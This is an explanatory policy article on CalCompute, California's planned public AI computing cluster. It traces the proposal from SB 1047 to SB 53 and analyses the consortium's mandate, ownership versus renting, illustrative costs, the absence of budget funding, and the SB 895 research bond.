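# CalCompute: California's Planned Public Computing Cluster, from SB 1047 to SB 53

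## How the proposal passed from SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute is a planned public cloud computing cluster for artificial intelligence (AI) in California. So far it exists only in section 11546.8 of the Government Code, which the Legislature added through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025. The section provides for a 14-member state consortium to write a plan for the cluster, but does not order anyone to build it. It takes effect only if the Legislature makes an appropriation, a legal authorisation to spend state money, for the purpose. The idea goes back to a far more contentious bill, SB 1047 of 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

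### Compute, and who has it

"Compute" is the industry's word for the processing power needed to train, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A cluster is a set of machines with these chips, connected by a fast network so they can work together on one job. In a cloud cluster, users connect remotely and get time on the machines without owning them.

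Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 set a size for CalCompute, but SB 1047's rules for private companies give an idea of the quantities involved. The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "computing cluster" as networked machines with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, and applied its safety rules to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A cluster at that lower limit would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because machines run below their theoretical peak.

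Access to compute became a political question because few organisations can pay for it. In January 2025, Natalie Foster, president of the advocacy group Economic Security Project, argued in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the infrastructure. Legislative staff worried more about universities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quoted a March 2024 Washington Post report that Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 for all its work. Comparing an entire company with one research group overstates the gap between a firm and a university. The same report also gave a fairer measure, the number of significant machine learning models each sector produced. In 2022 industry produced 32 and academics three, whereas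 in 2014 most breakthroughs had still come from universities.

### From building a cluster to writing a plan

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Most of the bill dealt with companies that train the largest AI models. They would have had to follow written safety protocols and be able to shut a model down. The CalCompute provisions came near the end of the bill. The April 16 version would have required California's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create the cluster, which was to focus primarily on research into the safe and secure deployment of large-scale AI models and on equitable innovation.

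The consultants were to come from national laboratories, universities, professional associations and the private sector. The April text required their plan to cover the dominant cloud providers and their prices, a way of choosing projects, and the state's spending on training technology workers. The consultants also had to design a process for judging the downstream harms of how people used the cluster, and survey the computing capacity and expertise California could call on quickly in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. Each year the department would send the Legislature a progress report from them. The April text gave no date for finishing the cluster.

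The Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1. In a statement that day, Economic Security California Action (2024), a sponsor of the bill, welcomed a measure that "will create CalCompute" for researchers, academics and startups. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill while a legislator carries it as author. The statement did not mention that the CalCompute section would become operative only upon an appropriation in a budget act, a condition in both the April text and the final one.

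The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. By then the CalCompute clause had changed. In the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the parent agency of the Department of Technology, would "develop a framework" for creating CalCompute. GovOps would send the resulting report to the Legislature by January 1, 2026. The clause did not require anyone to create the cluster, and it did not specify what would happen after the report.

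Legislators dropped the primary focus on safety research along with the instruction to build the cluster. The new purpose, which was broader and vaguer, was to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by fostering research that benefits the public and by widening access to computing. Legislators also removed the emergency survey, the process for judging downstream harms and the yearly progress reports. They added a deadline, an explicit requirement to analyze what the cluster would cost the state, and a preference for housing it at the University of California (UC).

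The August text weakened the proposal less than the change of verb suggests. The April text also required a plan first, which consultants would produce, and it set no deadline for having anything running. The consultants' work depended on an appropriation, as the consortium's did. But an appropriation under the April text would have set a department to work on creating a cluster, while under the August text it would have paid for a report.

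### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens with a summary of the bill that covers the safeguards for model developers and computing providers and the Board of Frontier Models, a proposed state oversight body. The summary does not mention CalCompute.

CalCompute is also missing from Newsom's main objections to SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints them at length. Newsom argued that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation to rest on empirical analysis of the technology's direction. These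 objections all concern the safety rules. A California governor can strike individual items only from appropriations, so Newsom could not reject those rules and keep the computing clause. He signed a very similar clause a year later, which is better evidence that he did not object to CalCompute.

On the day of the veto, three groups that had supported the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the decision a setback and promised further work on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The following January, Foster focused on the computing clause, writing in CalMatters that lawmakers should not let it "die on the vine" with the rest of the bill.

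### The return in SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy from March 5 held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills, has only two parts. One protected employees of the largest AI developers who report serious risks. The other was the CalCompute clause of SB 1047, with the same section number and nearly the same words. Wiener had moved the report's due date to January 1, 2027, and widened the funding condition so that an appropriation in a budget act "or other measure" would satisfy it. By the March 27 version, the clause also required the consortium's members to serve unpaid and the consortium to dissolve after submitting its report.

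The sponsors were Economic Security California Action and two AI policy groups, Encode and Secure AI Project. In this form the bill met almost no resistance. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee approved it 13 to 0, and Senate Judiciary Committee staff reported in April that they had received no opposition. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0. That was the closest CalCompute came to a vote of its own, although the bill also included whistleblower protections.

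After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 based on that report. The July 8 version added the bill's controversial transparency requirements. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols, issue a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

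Opponents appeared in the record with these additions. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed letters from Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber's coalition. Both criticized the definition of catastrophic risk, the thresholds that decided which developers the bill covered, and the amount of detail companies would have to disclose. The coalition also wanted changes to the whistleblower provisions. Neither objected to CalCompute in its letter, and Chamber of Progress explicitly said it opposed the bill because of the "recent amendments".

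The coalition's second letter, sent in September and included in the same committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), does not object to the cluster either. The committee printed nothing from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, so that group's reasons are harder to know. In its July letter, the coalition described its 2024 position on SB 1047 as an objection to equating a model's size with its risk. Foster remembered the press coverage of that bill as mostly about its safety provisions, with CalCompute "hidden" inside. The dispute over SB 1047 was clearly about provisions other than the cluster, though neither recollection proves that no one opposed the cluster in 2024.

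The CalCompute clause committed no money and imposed nothing on any company, so industry perhaps had little reason to spend effort on it. The sponsors' coalition gave it a paragraph in its July letter, arguing that CalCompute would open AI research to universities and small startups and pointing to a similar cluster then under way in New York. Anthropic, the AI developer, wrote in support of SB 53 in September but discussed only the safety and whistleblower provisions. UC was not among the registered supporters in April but had joined them by July.

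Between July and September, Wiener made concessions on the developers' duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of the changes the committee listed affected CalCompute, but the clause became less prominent. The bill's subject line still began with the word "CalCompute" in July, but by September it read "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

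The legislative findings, which state a bill's purpose at its start, show the same shift. In SB 1047, legislators declared that the state had an essential role in making compute accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has sixteen findings, none of which concern access to compute.

In his statement for the September analysis, Wiener still said the cluster would "conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large-scale AI models, almost word for word the purpose in the April 2024 text. The enacted clause contains no such purpose. Safety researchers may well get time on the cluster if the state ever builds it, but the statute gives them no priority over other users.

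Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The table compares the CalCompute clause at three stages.

| | Early SB 1047 (April 16, 2024) | Final SB 1047 (August 2024) | Enacted SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Department of Technology, through consultants | Consortium within GovOps | Consortium within GovOps, which dissolves after reporting |
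| Task | Create the cluster, with safe deployment research as its primary focus | Develop a framework for creating the cluster | Develop a framework for creating the cluster |
| Deadline | None for the cluster; yearly progress reports | Report by January 1, 2026 | Report by January 1, 2027 |
| Funding condition | Appropriation in a budget act | Appropriation in a budget act | Appropriation in a budget act or other measure |

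The Office of the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), describes the computing clause, under the heading "Innovation", as establishing a new consortium "called CalCompute". The statute gives that name to the cluster and leaves the consortium unnamed. The announcement also omitted the funding condition, so a reader could easily suppose that the consortium was about to start work.

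## What the law asks the consortium to design

In section 11546.8, the Legislature decided a few features of the cluster and left the rest for the consortium to recommend in its framework report.

### What the statute fixes in advance

Subdivision (b) keeps the two purposes from SB 1047, which are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing. It ties the second to "equitable innovation", a term it does not define. The two purposes can conflict. A cluster that ran only the university projects most likely to produce public knowledge would serve the first purpose well but would not help a small company that cannot afford a commercial cloud.

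Subdivision (c) only weakly favors UC as the host. The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within the university "to the extent possible", so another host could take it if UC declined. Wiener told legislators in September 2025 that more than one California campus had asked to host the cluster, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He did not name the campuses or say whether they belonged to UC. If UC becomes the host, subdivision (j) lets it accept private donations for the cluster. The subdivision does not restrict who may give, so a chip or cloud company could donate.

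Subdivision (d) is much firmer, requiring CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to operate and maintain it, and staff to train and help its users. The statute does not name the owner, though with UC as host it would presumably be the university or the state. Giving researchers vouchers for commercial clouds would not be enough on its own, but the list is a minimum, so CalCompute could also rent capacity.

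The Legislature therefore chose owning over renting before anyone had studied the question. The consortium must analyze what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, but it does not have to compare that with the cost of renting. Members could still recommend renting in their report, but a rented system would not be CalCompute as the section describes it.

### The seven elements of the report

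Subdivision (f) lists what the report must contain.

| Element | Required content | Main question for the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| A | Survey of California's public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure | How much usable capacity already exists? |
| B | Cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible funding sources | How large should the cluster be? |
| C | Recommended governance and ongoing operation | Who would run it? |
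| D | Recommended terms of use, including a process for choosing users and projects | Who gets time, and at what price? |
| E | Analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair routes into it | Whom should CalCompute train? |
| F | Details of any proposed deals with companies or other nongovernmental bodies | How far may private firms take part? |
| G | Ways to give priority to the current public sector workforce | Which jobs should public employees do? |

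The section does not mention the cluster's size, which the consortium must choose before it can estimate a cost. It also does not mention price, although element D is broad enough to cover it. Element F allows private partners if the consortium shows that each deal is consistent with the UC preference and the ownership requirement.

The statute also does not define the users. The word "startup" does not appear in section 11546.8, although supporters regularly describe CalCompute as a resource for startups. In July 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the cluster would support "AI research and safety testing". The consortium could recommend a share for safety work under element D, or omit one.

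While the bill was still pending, Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves of University College London wrote in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025) that SB 53 offered no specifics and only set up a commission to study the idea. They overlooked the ownership requirement and the UC preference, but their criticism is fair on size, users and price.

### Fourteen seats, eight of them the Secretary's

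The Secretary of Government Operations, whom the governor appoints, chooses eight of the consortium's 14 members. Four must represent UC and other academic research institutions and national laboratories, and four must be experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations whose workers the technology affects. The Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

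The Secretary thus appoints eight of the 14 members. The section sets no voting rule, but under simple majority voting, those eight could adopt a report without support from the other six. The Secretary's appointees might not agree with each other, though. UC's representatives would have an interest in hosting the cluster, while those from other universities might care more about access to it. The statute does not specify how many of the four academic seats go to UC.

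The fixed categories were added after the March 2025 bill text archived by AGORA, which gave no number of seats for each group and also allowed staff from other state agencies to serve. The final version gives labour three seats, and two of the report elements concern the workforce. No seats are reserved for startups, though the Secretary could choose a founder as one of the technical experts.

The makeup of the consortium matters because technology companies have a stake in what it recommends. Matt Davies and Jai Vipra studied public computing programmes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. In *Computing Commons* (2025), they recommended that governments protect such programmes from industry lobbying through independent advisory bodies with varied membership and clear rules on conflicts of interest. The consortium's membership is varied, but Section 11546.8 has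 no conflict-of-interest rule of its own. General state ethics law may still apply.

### From a report to a cluster

Once the consortium has reported and dissolved, as subdivision (i) requires, nobody is responsible for carrying out its recommendations, and the Legislature does not have to respond to them. Building CalCompute as a state project would require a further decision and funding from the Legislature.

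Several of the bill's supporters described it as if that decision had already been made. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "establishes a public cloud compute cluster". On the day of the signing, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) celebrated "the creation of a public option for computing power". Teri Olle, the group's director, went further in Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025), saying that "we have an investment in the computing power", although the heading of the enacted bill reads "Appropriation: NO".

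The Office of the Governor of California correctly described the consortium's task as developing a framework. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), addressed to the Senate, is about safety oversight and federal standards and does not mention the cluster.

Whether a finished CalCompute would be a public option would depend largely on what the consortium recommended under elements C and D. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a survey from Vanderbilt University, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) use the term for services that a government funds and runs alongside private ones. Their example is Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which is open to commercial users as well as public researchers. They put Empire AI, New York's university cluster, in a separate category because the state mainly supplies money while universities make the technical decisions for their own researchers.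 A UC cluster open only to academics would be more like Empire AI.

### Owning or renting

The sponsors' main argument is Foster's, about the dominance of three cloud companies. Economic Security California Action argued in *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) that these companies shut out researchers, entrepreneurs and public institutions. In CalMatters, Foster compared a public cluster to the Postal Service and argued that it would complement private providers without replacing them. Olle also cited the Little Hoover Commission, a state body that reviews government efficiency, which recommended a compute centre in December 2024. She told legislators that technological independence was one of the commission's reasons.

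If dependence on three companies is the problem, owning a cluster has a clear advantage over giving researchers vouchers, since they would probably spend many of the vouchers with those same companies. Davies and Vipra raise this objection to state subsidies for using commercial clouds, which they call market-based provision. They also credit this approach with letting users choose the hardware that suits them and with leaving private firms to bear more of the risk when technology or demand changes.

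An owner has to choose the hardware years in advance. Britain built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely from general-purpose processors, which are poor at AI work, and some of the experts Davies and Vipra interviewed thought this was the wrong choice. India dropped a plan for a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs in favour of subsidies. According to Sitaraman and Parek, ten companies offered more than 18,000 GPUs at a discount for 36 months while keeping ownership of the machines. The government gave priority to the lowest bidders, and critics worried that the rented chips would be near the end of their useful life.

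Owning a cluster also leaves the state dependent on chip makers. The designers of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Intel GPUs partly because they feared that Nvidia's proprietary software would tie them to Nvidia's chips. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that governments that buy hardware only for AI have fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power. CalCompute could reduce its users' reliance on the big cloud companies but still spend much of its budget on one company's chips.

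Both studies have some connection to the bill's sponsors. The Economic Security Project co-hosted the conference that led to Sitaraman and Parek's paper, and Davies and Vipra interviewed Olle as one of more than 20 policymakers and experts. The studies help identify risks, but they do not prove that the Legislature chose correctly. Neither measured whether owned clusters produced more research per dollar than rented ones.

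The most hostile argument comes from Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and previously worked in government supercomputing. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to a September 2024 paper, co-written by Sitaraman, which proposed that the federal government build its own AI capacity at every level from chips to applications. Lockwood was not writing about CalCompute, and he says he is not an expert in AI or policy, but two of his objections apply to any government-owned cluster.

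Staffing is one difficulty. Lockwood argues that governments cannot solve it just by paying more, because skilled people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers. CalCompute would need people to run the machines and help users, and element G requires the consortium to consider how CalCompute could favour existing public employees. Lockwood's objection is weaker here than against its original target, because the expertise needed to keep a cluster running is less rare than the expertise needed to compete with the leading AI companies. The consortium still has reason to check whether current employees have the skills before promising them the jobs.

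He also objects that if a legislature fails to pass a budget, GPUs may sit idle for days or weeks while losing value. A renter may be able to stop paying, depending on the contract. UC could reduce this problem with donations or other income, but the statute doesn't guarantee either.

Lockwood praises the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which provide large research computers with the help of contractors and technology companies. A cluster at UC with private partners would be fairly close to that model. He does not conclude that governments should rent, and his critique applies most strongly to a state agency that tries to do everything itself, which section 11546.8 does not require.

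### Researchers, startups and the same GPUs

Nagar and Eaves make the case for public computing from the economics of public goods. Anyone can use a published scientific result without leaving less for others, so the university that produced it captures little of its value and needs outside support. As research comes to depend on AI, that support has to include compute. The argument applies less well to startups than to universities and nonprofits, and Nagar and Eaves note that startups in the United States may be able to turn to private investors.

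The sponsors want startups included because one of their aims is to increase competition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, made the same argument at the September hearing, calling the cost of compute a barrier to entering the market. The disagreement is about CalCompute's purpose. Researchers should come first if it is meant to fund knowledge that markets underfund, but if it is meant to bring new companies into the market, a cluster for academics alone would not do that.

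Making startups eligible may not be enough to get them to use CalCompute. Davies and Vipra found that academics remain the main users of many public programmes, and that the benefits can go to people who already know how to use such systems. Newcomers often need help with software and the application process. The user-support staff in subdivision (d) could therefore do as much to widen access as the eligibility rules.

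An example shows how much the allocation rule matters. Suppose CalCompute has 64 GPUs free for four weeks, or 43,008 GPU-hours (64 × 24 × 28). A university safety team with $15,000 wants 30,000 hours to test a tool for catching deceptive answers from AI models, and will publish its results. A startup with $60,000 wants 30,000 hours to train a model that spots wildfires, and will keep the model private.

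Under one rule, computing time is free and a panel ranks projects by public benefit, while the other lets anyone buy time at a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour.

| GPU-hours | Safety team | Startup | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel ranking, no charge | 30,000 | 13,008 | 0 |
| Flat fee of $2 | 7,500 | 30,000 | 5,508 |

The result depends on the panel ranking the safety team first because the team will publish. A panel that gave more weight to jobs or fire prevention might reverse the order. Publication could also be a condition of access. Nagar and Eaves report that EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, admits companies that commit to publishing the results of their work. The startup might refuse its 13,008 hours if it had to publish its results.

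Under the fee, the safety team gets a quarter of what it needs, while machines it could have used sit idle. A discount for academics would fix that but lose some revenue. The fee widens the startup's access only if $2 is less than a commercial cloud would charge. An equal split would give each side 21,504 hours, too few for either to finish. Section 11546.8 permits all of these rules.

### A cluster too small for frontier training

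Olle told the Assembly committee that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Microsoft rents computing to customers, so its total does not measure what its own researchers use or what a Stanford team could rent. The figures still give a sense of how big a public cluster would have to be to affect the market.

Nagar and Eaves estimate that the federal NAIRR pilot, which gives researchers computing time, provides about 3.77 exaFLOPS, equivalent to roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. They think this is probably too little for the country's researchers. If CalCompute were the same size, its chip count would be less than 0.3 percent of the number Olle attributed to Microsoft. A cluster that small would be unlikely to "dilute this concentrated market," as the Economic Security Project claims CalCompute will.

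Such a cluster could not realistically train a frontier model either. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 did. At 3.77 exaFLOPS, the cluster would take about 307 days to reach it with every chip running at its theoretical peak and no other users. At 40 percent of peak, a more realistic assumption, it would take just over two years. For a cluster of this size, these figures support Lockwood's view that it is "not tractable" for government to compete with the largest companies in building frontier models for safety research.

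Most of CalCompute's likely users would not need to train a large model. Davies and Vipra's interviewees reported that researchers and startups mainly want small groups of GPUs for development work, and that even modest access can transform what a small company can do. A cluster far too small to compete with Microsoft could still serve many of these users, so research access is a stronger argument for CalCompute than market competition.

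A modest cluster would help safety researchers study models that developers release for download. But the most advanced models are mostly proprietary, and Lockwood argues that research on them requires cooperation from the companies that own them. Section 11546.8 does not give CalCompute's users any right to examine those models, so buying more GPUs would not give researchers access to them.

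## What CalCompute would cost and who would pay

The framework report and the cluster itself would be separate expenses of very different sizes. GovOps estimated that the report would cost $2.5 million. Legislative staff published no cost figure for the cluster when they analyzed SB 53.

### The $2.5 million estimate

The estimate appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis from August. GovOps told the committee that the money would cover expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report, but it could not provide a breakdown. It expected to use contract workers because the bill allowed so little time. The committee's own range was wider, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. GovOps had left out travel and other expenses for the consortium's unpaid members,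 which the committee thought might total the low tens of thousands.

Without a breakdown, only a rough check is possible. In the same analysis, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on eight positions and outside consultants to enforce the rest of the bill, or $250,000 per position. At that rate, $2.5 million would pay for ten people for a year. That is a lot for one report, but this one has to cover all seven required elements. A later deadline might let GovOps use its own staff and spend less, although longer projects tend to cost more.

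The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which covers the bill's final version, gives the same figure. It credits the numbers to the Assembly committee and copies them almost word for word, so it is not an independent estimate. It also keeps a cost to the Department of Justice for setting up incident reporting, although the September amendments had given that job to the Office of Emergency Services.

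The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' only comments on the cluster itself were that operating it might cost UC an "unknown but potentially significant amount", and that private donations could offset some of the cost. The committee classed these costs as "cost pressures", a term legislative staff use for spending that a bill encourages but doesn't require. It did not discuss the price of the machines, which it could not have calculated because the bill doesn't specify the cluster's size.

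### A section that is not yet operative

The funding condition in subdivision (k) applies to all of section 11546.8. Until the Legislature appropriates money, the consortium does not legally exist, nobody has to appoint its members, and GovOps has no duty to submit a report by January 1, 2027. The parts of SB 53 that regulate AI developers are not subject to this condition.

The Legislature set no minimum amount in subdivision (k) and did not specify which state fund the money must come from. A small sum would apparently be enough if the Legislature appropriated it for CalCompute. General support for GovOps, or money for another UC computing project, probably would not count. A private gift would not satisfy the condition either, because only the Legislature can appropriate money. Subdivision (j), which lets UC accept donations for CalCompute, is inoperative for now, though UC already accepts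 private gifts under its general powers.

The section has no expiry date and no rule for a late appropriation. If the Legislature provided the money in July 2027, the section would become operative six months after the report was due. The consortium could probably still do its work, because it dissolves only when GovOps submits the report, and California courts usually treat an agency's deadline as "directory", meaning the agency can and should still act after missing it. The simplest remedy would be to set a new date in the bill that provides the money. GovOps would also need a new estimate, because the old one covered work only until January 1, 2027.

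### No sign of money in two budgets

SB 53 appropriated no money. When Newsom signed it in September 2025, the state had already adopted its budget for the 2025–26 fiscal year, which began on July 1, so money for that year would have had to come from a later amendment or another bill. The 2026–27 budget was the first regular chance to fund the consortium.

CalCompute does not seem to have been under active discussion in that budget. In April 2026 the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) listed one item for the GovOps Secretary's office on a subcommittee agenda, and it concerned a new education council. The final agreement came in late June. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report 2026-2027 Budget* (2026) itemizes what GovOps and UC would receive, and neither list includes the consortium or the cluster.

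The administration's summary of the enacted California State Budget is consistent with this. Its chapter *General Government and Statewide Issues* describes two AI items, neither related to CalCompute. The Department of Technology received $1 million to extend Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, to more departments. The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development received $400,000 a year to build relationships between universities, national laboratories and companies in fields such as AI and cloud platforms.

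The most useful evidence is a list published on August 26, 2026 by the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) covers new spending choices from the General Fund, the state's main account for tax revenue. It has four entries for GovOps and 25 for UC, but none for CalCompute. The smallest UC entry is $200,000, so a $2.5 million item would have been large enough to appear. The list also includes a few late additions to the 2025–26 budget, for library archives, family planning providers and struggling hospitals.

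The LAO shows $14.9 million for the California Institutes for Science and Innovation, a group of UC research centres, and the Assembly Budget Committee reports $41 million for a "common cloud data platform" at the community colleges. These entries could be mistaken for CalCompute funding, but nothing in either document connects them to section 11546.8.

The LAO list leaves out spending from the state's special funds. It also predates the last days of the session, when further budget bills were possible, as the Assembly Budget Committee had warned in June. Settling the matter completely would require checking the text of both budget acts and all their amendments. But an appropriation missing from all four documents would have to be very late or very obscure, so Section 11546.8 was almost certainly still inoperative after the 2026–27 budget.

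A shortage of money does not fully explain this. The LAO list adds up to about $5.7 billion for 2026–27, and GovOps's estimate for the report is less than 0.05 percent of that. UC Berkeley received $5.3 million for stadium lighting, more than twice the estimate. More likely, no one with enough influence over the budget made CalCompute a priority. Some legislators may also have hesitated to pay for a plan whose next step would be a much larger request.

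### What a cluster might cost

In their letter in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses document, the sponsors compare CalCompute to New York's cluster, Empire AI, but give no price or chip count. The federal NAIRR pilot, which Nagar and Eaves estimate has about 5,000 GPUs, is a better guide to size. The illustration below uses one smaller cluster and one larger one.

The prices are round assumptions, not market quotes or official estimates. The chips, servers and network cost $50,000 per GPU and last five years. The building, power supply and cooling cost $18,000 per GPU and last 15 years. Each GPU, with its share of the equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The small cluster employs 15 people and the large one 40, at $250,000 each including benefits.

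| | 1,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $50 million | $500 million |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $18 million | $180 million |
| Total before opening | $68 million | $680 million |
| Electricity per year | $2.6 million | $26.3 million |
| Staff per year | $3.8 million | $10 million |
| Full yearly cost, including replacement | $17.6 million | $148.3 million |
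| Cost per available GPU-hour | $2.01 | $1.69 |

The full yearly cost includes a fifth of the chips' price and a fifteenth of the building's price, so that the owner can replace each when it wears out. It excludes interest. Replacing equipment accounts for over half the yearly cost of the small cluster and about two thirds of the yearly cost of the large one. The large cluster is cheaper per hour only because it spreads its staff over more machines. A real buyer of 10,000 GPUs might also get a discount.

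An owner pays for every hour, whether or not anyone uses the machines, while a customer who rents on demand pays only for the hours used. Owning is therefore cheaper when the share of hours in use exceeds the owner's cost per available hour divided by the hourly rental price. The small cluster costs $2.01 per available hour, so at a rental price of $3 it breaks even when it is in use 67 percent of the time.

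| Rental price per GPU-hour | Break-even use, 1,000 GPUs | Break-even use, 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | Never | 85% |
| $3 | 67% | 56% |
| $4 | 50% | 42% |

These results are sensitive to how long the chips remain useful. If the state had to replace them every three years instead of five, the small cluster would cost $2.77 per available hour. At a rental price of $3, it would have to be in use 92 percent of the time to break even, a level few shared research systems could count on. Falling rental prices would also raise the break-even level, since the state would already have paid for its machines.

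The comparison makes renting look slightly too cheap because it counts all staff costs as costs of owning, although a state that rented would still need people to help researchers use the machines. Leaving out interest makes owning look too cheap. A long rental contract would also change the comparison, because the state would usually pay a lower hourly price but would have to pay for idle hours, as an owner does.

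CalCompute's current definition requires ownership, so the comparison with renting would matter only if legislators reconsidered that requirement. On these assumptions, the case for ownership depends on keeping the cluster busy, and the consortium would need evidence of demand from California's researchers before recommending a size.

### General Fund, donations and fees

The General Fund is the obvious source of money for the report, but using it to fund the cluster would be harder. In the illustration, opening even the small cluster takes $68 million, about three times the largest UC entry on the LAO list, which is $22.8 million for local news fellowships. The large cluster's $680 million is more than double the total of the list's education table.

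The Assembly Budget Committee reports that lawmakers withheld $129.7 million from UC in 2025 and later put off repaying it for another year, until 2027–28. UC might reasonably worry that money for a cluster would replace money it already expects. The state's projected operating deficit for 2029–30 had fallen from $23 billion in January to $8.4 billion, but the Legislature had just spent months arguing over cuts to health care and other services.

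Private donations could pay for much of the hardware, but one-time gifts are less suited to running costs, which recur every year. A donor who paid the full $68 million for the small cluster could still leave UC to find about $6.4 million a year for power and staff, plus another $50 million for new chips after five years. For the large cluster, power and staff would cost about $36 million a year.

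User fees of $2 per chip-hour would cover the small cluster's power and staff but not the replacement of its chips. If the cluster sold 70 percent of its chip-hours at that price, it would collect about $12.3 million a year. Power and staff would leave $5.9 million of that, and replacing the chips alone would cost $10 million a year. To cover every cost at that level of use, the cluster would have to charge $2.87, which may be more than a commercial provider charges. An academic discount would raise the price for other users further unless the state covered the difference.

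The consortium could combine these sources, for instance by using a gift to buy the first machines, fees to cover running costs and state money to replace the machines later. Replacement funding would be the easiest to neglect because it would not be needed until years after the cluster opened.

### The research bond

Another possible source of money appeared in January 2026, when Wiener introduced SB 895, a UC-sponsored bill to ask voters to approve a $23 billion bond for scientific research. In its announcement, *UC sponsors SB 895 to place a $23 billion bond*, the university presented the measure as protection for research under attack from Washington and aimed to put it on the November 2026 ballot.

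According to a CalMatters report republished as Piedmont Exedra's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?*, lawmakers cut the SB 895 bond from $23 billion to $12 billion, then to $5 billion after it missed the June deadline for the ballot. Wiener confirmed that some legislators had not wanted the bond to compete with a housing bond in November. In late August, the governor and legislative leaders agreed to put a $7.5 billion bond on the March 2028 ballot. LegiScan's *CA SB895* records the final votes on August 31 as 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 28 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill, according to UC Irvine's *SB 895*.

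The bond could probably pay for computing, though that was not its main purpose. The Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 895* (2026), a June analysis of the $12 billion version, lists many eligible fields, mostly in health, climate and natural resources. The list does not name computing or AI, but it includes "emerging technologies", and the bill described the fields as examples rather than limits. Grants could also pay to build research facilities. Lawmakers amended the bill heavily in August, but UC Irvine still describes the signed measure as covering emerging technologies and research facilities. Piedmont Exedra reports that $1 billion would go to UC and California State University for science facilities, and a cluster may fit best under that share.

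CalCompute would have to compete for the money. Under the June version, a new foundation inside GovOps would award grants by scientific merit after peer review and give priority to research that had lost federal funding. CalCompute could support such research, but its backers would have to show that it deserved the money more than a laboratory or a cancer study.

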